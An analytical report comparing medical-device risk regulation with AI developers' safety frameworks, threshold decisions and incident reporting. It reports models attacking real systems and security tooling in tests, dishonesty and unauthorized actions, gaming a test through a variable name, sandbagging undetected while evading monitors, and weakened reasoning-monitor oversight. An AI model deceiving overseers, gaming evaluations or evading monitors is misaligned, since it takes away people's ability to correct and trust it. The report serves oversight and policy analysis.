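- explain how the comparison affected its assessment,
- describe any benefits of keeping its models available or developing stronger ones, and
- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

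The benefits can include Anthropic's ability to contribute to safety research and policy. A pump maker could not count a comparable benefit under ISO's definition. Such benefits may be real, since researchers may need access to the most capable models to learn how to control them. But a company that considers itself more careful than its competitors could use this argument to justify almost any release. The argument would be more convincing if the company named the research that depended on the release and explained why internal access would not be enough.

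The board and the trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, probably because executives would be accepting a risk they consider high on the grounds that competitors impose a similar one anyway. Commercial pressure gives executives a motive to believe that argument, while the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Thezvi welcomes the rule but would also require this approval for any substantial increase in capabilities.

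The rule would still let the two executives approve an equally high risk themselves if Anthropic justified it by the model's benefits alone, without citing competitors. A rule based on the size of the risk would cover both cases.

Other developers have written less about how they weigh benefits. Meta said in its 2025 framework that it considers both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release models. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking abilities puts defenders at a disadvantage. Neither statement specifies how much benefit would justify how much risk.

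Most frameworks don't clearly define a risk limit that benefits could override. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined limit, outsiders can't tell whether a company found a risk acceptable or excused one that wasn't.

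### People who never agreed to the risk

Maestro patients accept the risk of surgery in the hope of losing weight, after a doctor has explained the risk and the possible benefit. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to cause may never have used the model, and had no chance to refuse the risk. This difference is the main weakness in applying device benefit-risk rules to AI.

A developer could learn only a limited amount from a survey like the FDA's. The 540 respondents helped the agency decide whether to offer patients a choice, and each patient could still say no. If 540 users of a model said they would accept a small risk of catastrophe, they would be accepting it for everyone else too.

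The pattern of harm also differs. If 10,000 patients each take a one in 10,000 risk of death, about one of them will die, and the FDA can withdraw the device if deaths run higher. A one in 10,000 chance of an event that kills a million people means an expected 100 deaths. Most likely nobody dies, but if the event happens, regulators learn of the mistake only after a million people have died.

Defenders of release can reply that medicine sometimes imposes risks on bystanders too. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread from vaccinated children to other people and, in rare cases, paralyse them. Governments used it for decades because it prevented far more paralysis than it caused. The US switched to a vaccine without live virus in 2000, by which time the oral vaccine was causing the few polio cases that still arose there.

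The polio example shows that a lack of individual consent does not always make a risk unacceptable. But the people exposed to the vaccine virus gained protection from polio, health authorities could count the injuries, and governments decided whether to use the vaccine. An AI catastrophe might harm people who had gained little from the model. There is no record of such events from which to estimate the risk, and in most cases the company that profits from a release decides whether it happens.

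Tests for infectious diseases are a closer match for some AI risks. A test that misses an infection can endanger the patient's family, but a good test prevents many more infections than it lets through. *Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues, explains a related principle that risk managers call "globally at least equivalent", which allows a risk if the organization has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much.

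A developer could apply this principle to hacking. Suppose criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year, spread evenly across small firms, and 2% succeed. After a new model is released, half the firms use it to repair their systems, and only 0.5% of attacks on them succeed. The other firms do nothing, and criminals using the same model succeed against them 3% of the time. Total successful attacks fall from 200 to 175, but those against the firms that made no repairs rise from 100 to 150. The release has shifted harm onto firms that may lack the money or staff to protect themselves. The developer could give defenders access first and help those firms with repairs. Under the logic of clause 7.4, it should take such steps before it relies on the lower total.

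Another reply is that withholding a useful model also harms people who had no say. If a model would help doctors diagnose cancer earlier, some patients will die because of a delay. A fair determination has to count those deaths, but it should count only the harm the delay causes.

Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year but also create a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an outbreak that kills ten million people. The outbreak risk averages 1,000 deaths a year, so in the first year an immediate release would cause as many deaths on average as it prevented. If the developer spent three months on safeguards that removed nine tenths of the risk, 250 people whom the model would have saved would die during the delay. Over the remaining nine months, the model would save 750 lives and cause an average of 75 deaths, a net gain of 675 lives. Restricted access could do better still if hospitals got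 the model immediately and the public had to wait. These numbers are invented, and a developer would know the outbreak risk much less precisely than the benefit.

Neither reply gives a company the authority to accept a risk for everyone else. For vaccines, governments make that decision, and voters can remove those governments. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

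### Marginal risk

The marginal-risk argument can be sound. In the earlier ransomware example, a model caused 100 extra successful attacks by raising attackers' success rate from 2% to 3%. If a competitor's model had already raised the rate to 2.8%, the new model would add only 20, and holding it back would not prevent the other 80.

If defenders can already use the competitor's model to find most of the same flaws, the new model's marginal benefit is smaller too. A company that counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors offer should count benefits the same way. Otherwise, it will be comparing the added risk with the total benefit.

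The argument can also make it seem that no one is responsible for the harm. Suppose two companies have each released an equally capable model without filters, and either model alone would be enough to cause the 100 extra successes. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would prevent none of them. Yet the two models together cause all 100, and the companies could prevent them by withdrawing both.

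A related objection is that small increases in risk can add up even when each is within a company's limit. Suppose each company accepts any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If the risks add up, ten releases a year at that limit would raise the yearly chance by three percentage points in three years, although no company had broken its rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way.

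The 510(k) route, which clears new medical devices by comparing them with older ones, has caused the same problem. Each device differs only slightly from the last, but the newest can differ greatly from any that was thoroughly tested. Critics call this predicate creep. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached the US market through such comparisons, and the company recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed repeat surgery.

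Developers can partly solve this by keeping the baseline fixed. OpenAI's second framework used the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore can't stay below that threshold merely because its competitors are just as dangerous. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total risk.

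A fixed baseline shows the accumulated risk but doesn't limit it, since Anthropic can still cite marginal risk when it decides whether to proceed. To stop small increases from adding up indefinitely, someone would have to limit the total risk and divide that limit among developers. If the limit were a one percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, ten releases that each added 0.1 points would use it up. The next developer would have to wait or reduce the risk from an existing model, however small the risk its own release would add.

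## Recording the decision and reopening it after release

No one could hold a developer to a shared risk limit, or to one it set itself, without a record of how the developer estimated each model's risks and why it accepted them. Medical device makers must keep such a record for every product and reopen the decision when new information contradicts it.

### One hazard's line through the file

The maker keeps its evidence in the risk management file, which can contain the documents or references to them. The file must let a reader trace each hazard to its analysis, evaluation, safeguards and residual risk, as van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (2022), so an empty entry means that somebody skipped a step.

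For the morphine pump, the line for uncontrolled flow might look like this. The numbers are the invented ones from earlier.

| Entry | Uncontrolled flow of morphine |
|---|---|
| Chain of events | Someone takes the tube out of the pump while the patient is still connected, and forgets to close it |
| Harm | Slowed breathing and death (catastrophic) |
| First estimate | Two deaths in 100,000 infusions: unacceptable |
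| Safeguard | A clamp that shuts the tube automatically |
| Evidence that it is in place | The design drawing and a factory check of every pump |
| Evidence that it works | 120 bench tests without a failure, so at 95% confidence it fails no more than one time in 40 |
| New risk from the safeguard | The clamp could stick shut and stop treatment (this has its own line) |
| Residual risk | Five deaths in ten million infusions: investigate |
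| Verdict | Acceptable under the plan; the engineers recorded why each further safeguard was impracticable |
| What to watch after sale | Reports of free flow |

Each entry points to a dated document. An assessor who doubts the estimate of residual risk can open the bench-test report and check whether the engineers tested worn clamps or only new ones. If the clamp had been part of the design from the start, the maker would have left out the first estimate, because van Vroonhoven advises against estimating the risk of a device that nobody plans to build.

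Before selling the pump, the maker must review whether it has carried out its plan, whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, and whether it has a way to collect information once the pump is in use, so that it can discover its own mistakes.

The file is confidential, although FDA inspectors and notified bodies can read it. For devices that need premarket approval, the FDA publishes a Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data, which covers the approved use, the known risks, the alternatives, the studies and the agency's reasons. Anyone could read in the Maestro implant's summary that it had missed its targets. For a pump that goes through the 510(k) route, the public summary is usually much shorter and compares the pump with an older device. Neither document lets a reader follow a single hazard from start to finish. The device system depends much more on an assessor with access to the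 whole file than on public scrutiny.

### What AI developers publish

Frontier developers publish far more than device makers do, but usually no official has to read what they leave unpublished. Most new models come with a system card, a long document on the model's test results, behaviour and safeguards. Some companies also publish reports on how they applied their safety frameworks.

In Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, a reader can follow the first part of the trace for hacking. Staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of that phase AI could automate. The report then gives the model's test results and the conclusion that the model had not reached the critical level.

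The links between the results and the verdict are harder to follow. The summary of results records that the model met the alert threshold, but not what the threshold was or how much cheaper an attack becomes when a model can solve 11 of 12 hard challenges. Google also writes that its safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", but not by how much. It estimated the harm from biological and chemical weapons, mainly to decide which scenarios deserved the most attention, and called those estimates highly uncertain. It made no such estimate for automated AI research because it had no historical data.

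Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to a device file. Under Anthropic's policy, each report must describe the threats, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. The company must also explain where its safeguards have changed since the previous report, which internal uses it has approved, and which of its goals it missed. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February.

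Risk Reports don't accompany every release, and each report covers events up to a date no more than 30 days before its publication. Someone who wants the full reasoning behind one release may have to combine a system card, an interim analysis and a Risk Report that appears months later.

The second Risk Report, a 186-page document published on August 14, 2026, also covers an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). After incidents in hacking tests, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon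 filters off* (2026).

That candour is useful, but readers have no limit to compare "low" with. The pump's maker has said where one death in a million falls on its matrix, which determines whether the pump's residual risk is acceptable. Anthropic has published no equivalent for its scale, so two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the rating.

The August report has no chapter, rating or threshold for hacking, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but finds the omission odd. A device maker that had identified a hazard would have to record it and then justify calling the risk small.

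OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions in which that justification might no longer hold. Those conditions are the closest AI counterpart to the last entry in the pump's line. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards, but it doesn't promise in the framework to show outsiders the justification itself.

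### Reviewers with access to the full record

An outside reviewer who can read the confidential material could do part of a notified body's job. Anthropic requires such a review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their findings but can't stop a release.

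METR has shown the value of such access. In March 2026 it read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That finding doesn't mean the risk was high, because a poorly supported claim can still be true.

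The second review came after release, which limited what it could achieve. METR (2026) posted it in May, when customers had been using Opus 4.6 since February, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An FDA reviewer who found the same gap in an application for premarket approval could have delayed approval until the company filled it.

The trust had not requested a review of the August report when it appeared, though METR later examined the part on automated research. Anthropic had its own model Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model's review took 24 minutes and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also criticized Anthropic for removing all mention of an informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A model can read more internal records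 in half an hour than a human reviewer could in a month. But it's a poor check on the risk that Anthropic's models are misaligned, because a misaligned reviewer might hide the evidence.

### How the frameworks scored

All these records depend on the safety frameworks in which the companies commit to producing the evidence. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the relevant quotations and their reasoning.

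Anthropic had the highest total score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best existing commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
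| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying commitments its competitors have already made. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow audits and risk committees from other industries. Even so, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Combining the best commitments helps least with analysing risk, where some of the methods don't exist yet.

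The study graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it controls 34% of its risks. The study mostly checked whether a commitment was there, not how good it was, and the scores involved judgment. The benchmark came from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed their frameworks, so the ranking may be out of date.

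Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. This finding matters more than the ranking because vague wording weakens any law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks.

### Who can overrule the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised to "consider" a pause can keep that promise just by discussing one. The law lets California punish a developer after a violation, but gives the state no power to approve or refuse a release.

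New York's RAISE Act no longer includes a ban on unreasonably risky releases. It will also rely on penalties after a violation, allowing fines from January 2027 of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding information, requiring safeguards, and restricting or recalling a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. But signatories of the Code of Practice judge for themselves whether the risks are acceptable, and the Commission can intervene only once it has reason to.

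A notified body acts earlier, because it can refuse a device the certificate it needs for sale in the EU. It can also suspend or withdraw the certificate later. The FDA can refuse to clear or approve a device, withdraw an approval and order a recall. In each case the maker has to supply the evidence, so missing evidence keeps the product off the market.

One of the US federal proposals, none of which is law yet, came from Anthropic and would have put the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the confidential bill in October, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some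 state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

The bill's standard would be very hard to meet for the risks that worry developers most. If evaluators cannot rule out that a model helps people make weapons, the model would stay off the market under the FDA's logic but could be released under the bill's. A defender of the bill's approach could argue that officials with full discretion might block models for political reasons, and that a court is a safeguard against that.

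### Reopening a decision about a device

Device makers know their estimates will sometimes be wrong. Van Vroonhoven describes four steps that ISO requires after sale. The maker sets up a system for collecting information, collects it actively instead of waiting for complaints, reviews whether it matters for safety, and acts on it. In the review, the maker checks whether there is a new hazard, whether a known risk has become unacceptable, whether the benefits no longer outweigh the overall risk, and whether the state of the art has changed. If any of these is true, the maker has to go back to the file.

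In the pump example, the engineers expect one free flow in every 40,000 infusions and a death in 2% of those cases. Over the first million infusions, that comes to 25 free flows and an average of half a death. The matrix allows up to one death per million infusions, or 50 free flows at the same 2% death rate.

Suppose hospitals report 40 free flows. If the engineers' estimate were right, the chance of 40 or more would be about one in 300, so the clamp is probably failing more often than the bench tests suggested. The revised risk is 0.8 deaths per million, which is still within the limit, so the maker can repair the clamp before the risk exceeds it. A maker that counted only deaths would probably have seen one or none and learned almost nothing. But if hospitals report only half of all free flows, the true number is 80 and the risk is already unacceptable.

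US law requires a device maker to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA puts most of these reports in a public database.

If the problem is serious enough, the maker recalls the device, usually without waiting for an order. A recall can mean returning the product, but the FDA also uses the word for repairs made on site, such as a software update at the hospital.

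Makers of devices that use machine learning can get some later changes approved in advance. The maker describes the changes it intends to make in a predetermined change control plan, along with how it will develop and test each one and what risks each could bring. For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, the plan might let the maker retrain the software on images from new scanners and install the retrained version without another application, provided that it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set.

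### Reopening a decision about a model

A developer that hosts its own model can see how people use it, while a pump maker has to wait for hospitals to report. Anthropic (2026) published cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to judge how far AI had increased each attacker's speed, scale and depth. A developer can use such cases to correct its pre-release estimates of uplift. Anthropic also takes reports from outsiders through an email address for safety problems and a bug bounty. These channels suit researchers who find a jailbreak but are less useful to ransomware victims, who seldom know whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

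Monitoring also works only where the company has turned it on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

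Anthropic then corrected its February report, which had omitted the contractor platforms as a place where misuse could happen, and raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The filters were not in place everywhere, even if they worked perfectly where they ran. This correction is what ISO means by reopening a file over a hazard the maker had missed.

No outside authority forced this disclosure, and the reporting rules for AI probably didn't require it. The deadlines in the AI rules are similar to those for devices, and in some cases shorter.

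| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| US, device makers | 30 days, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| EU, device makers | 15 days, 10 for a death, two for a serious public health threat |
| EU Code of Practice, AI developers | 15 days for serious harm to health, 10 for a death, five for a serious security breach, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
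| California, AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, AI developers (from 2027) | 72 hours |

The two deadlines have different triggers. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires that someone has already been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A filter that was off for 11 months without known harm fits neither description. A pump maker that had shipped thousands of pumps without their clamps would have had to tell the FDA even if no patient had died. California also exempts its incident reports from public records requests, so other developers can't readily learn from them.

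When the law doesn't require a company to report incidents, outsiders can only ask about them, whereas an FDA inspector with questions about a pump can demand the manufacturer's records. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems. Rep. Casar then asked in a public letter which models, tests and dates the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). He wrote that the company had failed to answer fully the first time.

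OpenAI has set out when it will reopen a decision under EU rules. It updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or after further training has changed what the model can do. It also checks every six months whether its most capable models need an update. But it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Under the first exception, OpenAI could miss a failing safeguard, such as a filter that attackers have learned to bypass undetected.

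AI developers have no equivalent of the pre-approved change plan. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed the model's biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests. Staff rewrote the rules for what the filter should allow, consulted experts inside and outside the company, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. This procedure was sensible, and biologists benefited from not having to wait for a regulator. But checking that the filter "generally" caught harmful requests left Anthropic free to accept any test result. A change plan would have committed the company beforehand to a minimum share of harmful requests that the new filter had to catch.

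If a change isn't enough, the developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos in June.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them, run them on a private computer and pass them on. The developer can delete its own copy, ask websites to remove theirs and release a safer version, but attackers will keep the copies they have. An order from the European Commission to recall the model would affect only the companies and websites that obey it.

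Medical implants pose a milder form of this problem. When a maker recalls a heart valve, it gets back the unused ones, but surgeons usually leave a working valve in the patient because a second operation could do more harm. The maker can at least find out which patients have the valve, and the number of valves in use stops growing. People can keep copying a model after a recall, and nobody has a list of who holds the copies.

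After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still learn that it was wrong but can do little about it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has misjudged a model, and that the mistake would cause $10 million of damage a month. If it hosts the model and needs three months to notice the mistake and withdraw the model, the expected damage is $3 million. If it publishes the weights and criminals find them useful for two years, the expected damage is $24 million. To reduce that to $3 million, the developer would have to cut the chance of a misjudgment to 1.25% before publication.

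Evaluators should also undo the refusal training and let specialists retrain the model on dangerous material, since attackers can do both. The safety margin has to allow for scaffolds improving over all the years people may use the model, not just until the next test.

Supporters of open weights have good arguments. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model in ways they can't study a hosted one, and a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. The marginal-risk argument also applies if an equally capable model is already free to download. The stricter standard doesn't rule out publication, since a model far below every threshold could meet it easily.

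If a model is closer to a threshold, the developer could host it for a year and publish the weights only if actual use supports the original estimate. That year would show how many people attempt misuse and what they try. It would show less about what they could do without the safeguards, so the developer would still have to test that separately.

Theft of a hosted model's weights creates the same problem. A developer that relies on being able to withdraw a model therefore needs evidence before release that its security would prevent this theft.

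## What developers did when results neared a threshold

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made at least ten public decisions about models that came close to a danger level or worried their developers for other reasons. The table shows the rule in force for each decision and whether the company wrote the deciding criterion before seeing the results.

| Model | Line in force | Evidence | Decision | Criterion written first? |
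|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Lower weapons threshold | Anthropic could not rule it out | Release with ASL-3 safeguards | Yes, but Anthropic relaxed part of ASL-3 eight days earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automated research threshold | Staff judged it below, with growing doubt | Release | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None for hacking | A leap in hacking ability | Selected organizations only | No |
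| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | "High" for hacking | OpenAI rated it "High" | Staggered release at the US government's request | No |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None for hacking | Same class of model as Mythos | Public release with safeguards | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | "Critical" for hacking | Successful attacks on a real browser and operating system | Delay, then release with limits on hacking features | The threshold, yes; the standard for safeguards, only in general terms |
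| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's safety and alignment "bar" | Dishonesty and unauthorized actions in tests | Cancelled | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google's critical capability levels | Safety concerns | Limited release | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Novel weapons threshold | Anthropic judged it below | No extra restriction on this ground | Yes, revised in May |
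| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Anthropic's standard for misuse filters | The filters fell short | General release paused | Unclear |

Company executives made nearly all of these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit.

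### Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 with ASL-3 protections because its staff could not rule out that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold. Its policy at the time required the protections in such cases, a rule Anthropic had adopted before it tested the model.

But Anthropic had also just changed what ASL-3 required. Its rules against theft of the weights had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a government. On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This removed an apparent requirement to protect the weights from a skilled employee who wanted to sell them.

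Anthropic called this a minor revision and published a marked-up version showing the change and its date. Few companies could reliably stop such an employee. But when a company relaxes a standard days before having to meet it, outsiders have reason to suspect that it fitted the standard to its existing security. Anthropic could have avoided that suspicion by keeping the old standard, releasing Opus 4 with a recorded exception and amending the footnote later.

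In February 2026 Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for entry-level AI research, though it called such assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had set that threshold in March 2025, so the criterion again predated the assessment.

When Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it acted as though the model had. With Opus 4.6, it acknowledged growing doubt but still recorded that the model had not crossed the threshold. This made little practical difference, because the company wrote a sabotage report anyway. But the written threshold left more to judgment than it had for Opus 4. Staff had to decide what it means to fully replace a junior researcher, and two careful people could have disagreed about that given the same evidence.

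### Restrictions without a threshold

Anthropic had no threshold for hacking in April 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations. They used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

The missing threshold mattered more in June than in April. A company can be cautious without a threshold, but when it later widens access, outsiders need one to tell whether the safeguards have improved enough or the company has become more willing to take risks.

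The US government, too, restricted models without relying on a developer's threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for hacking, a level at which its framework permits release with sufficient safeguards. The Trump administration still asked for a slower release, and *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed government clearance to use the model.

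Anthropic's November verdict on Mythos 5.2 did depend on a published threshold, and the company judged that the model had not reached the level for novel chemical and biological weapons. It had revised that threshold on May 26 to match the danger it had in mind more closely. A change six months before a verdict is less suspicious than one eight days before a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger thezvi agreed with the verdict but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Because Anthropic found the model below the threshold, the case is weak evidence of what the company would do with a model above it.

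### Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. On August 6, after several days of tests on Astra, staff concluded that they could not rule out that the model met this definition. OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day.

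Before it had settled whether Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. The company's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

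On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra "Critical". Its evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built another set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two previously unreported flaws.

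OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on widely used, well-defended software and were not allowed to give it hints. Astra broke out of a browser's protective barrier after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

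The results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to justify a "High" rating, because the threshold's first condition refers to "many" hardened systems. It chose the stricter rating, which suggests that staff applied the threshold in good faith, although that rating was easier to accept because it still allowed a release.

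### Were Astra's safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI had to reduce the risk of severe harm "sufficiently" before releasing a "Critical" model, but its framework does not define "sufficiently" numerically. Staff described the safeguards in a confidential report. The Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

Some of the evidence for this was strong. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Attackers can keep trying, so OpenAI also relied on filters, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts and limits on the most advanced hacking features.

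Another test was based on the break-in at Hugging Face. Engineers gave each model very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A week after publishing the results, OpenAI added a caution that a model with no failures in its alignment tests may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because models can recognize tests.

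OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning had become a weaker safeguard. The monitors work best if a model has to write down a plan before carrying it out. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. When the institute told the models to follow a constraint on their written reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra could deliberately underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

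The institute had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It did not claim that Astra would evade monitors in practice. But the results also worried people inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to the newsletter Transformer.

OpenAI went ahead because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in the first place. That may have been the right decision. But the framework's thresholds covered weapons, hacking and AI research, and none limited how far monitoring could deteriorate, so a result showing that a safeguard OpenAI relied on had weakened did not automatically trigger any action.

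OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Anthropic, however, took about two months to offer the public a model of that class.

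### Astra's biology results

OpenAI had four tests for "High" biological capability, each with an "indicative" threshold set at the score of a strong human expert. Astra passed the threshold on three of them. One of those three had 60 questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a refusal can hide knowledge, and this raised the score to 90%. OpenAI had already used this rule for earlier models, and for Astra it led to a stricter verdict.

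The "Critical" level for biology was less settled. OpenAI retired two of its three tests and added three new ones. It had begun planning the replacements before it tested Astra, and the old tests had defects. In one, some versions of the model used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, but OpenAI had set these thresholds provisionally and expects to change them. It based the thresholds for the three new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored far enough below those three thresholds that slightly different ones would not have changed the result. In the older test that OpenAI kept, a model must predict which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.53, and the threshold was 0.60. If OpenAI had chosen 0.50, both Astra and Sol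 would have been above it.

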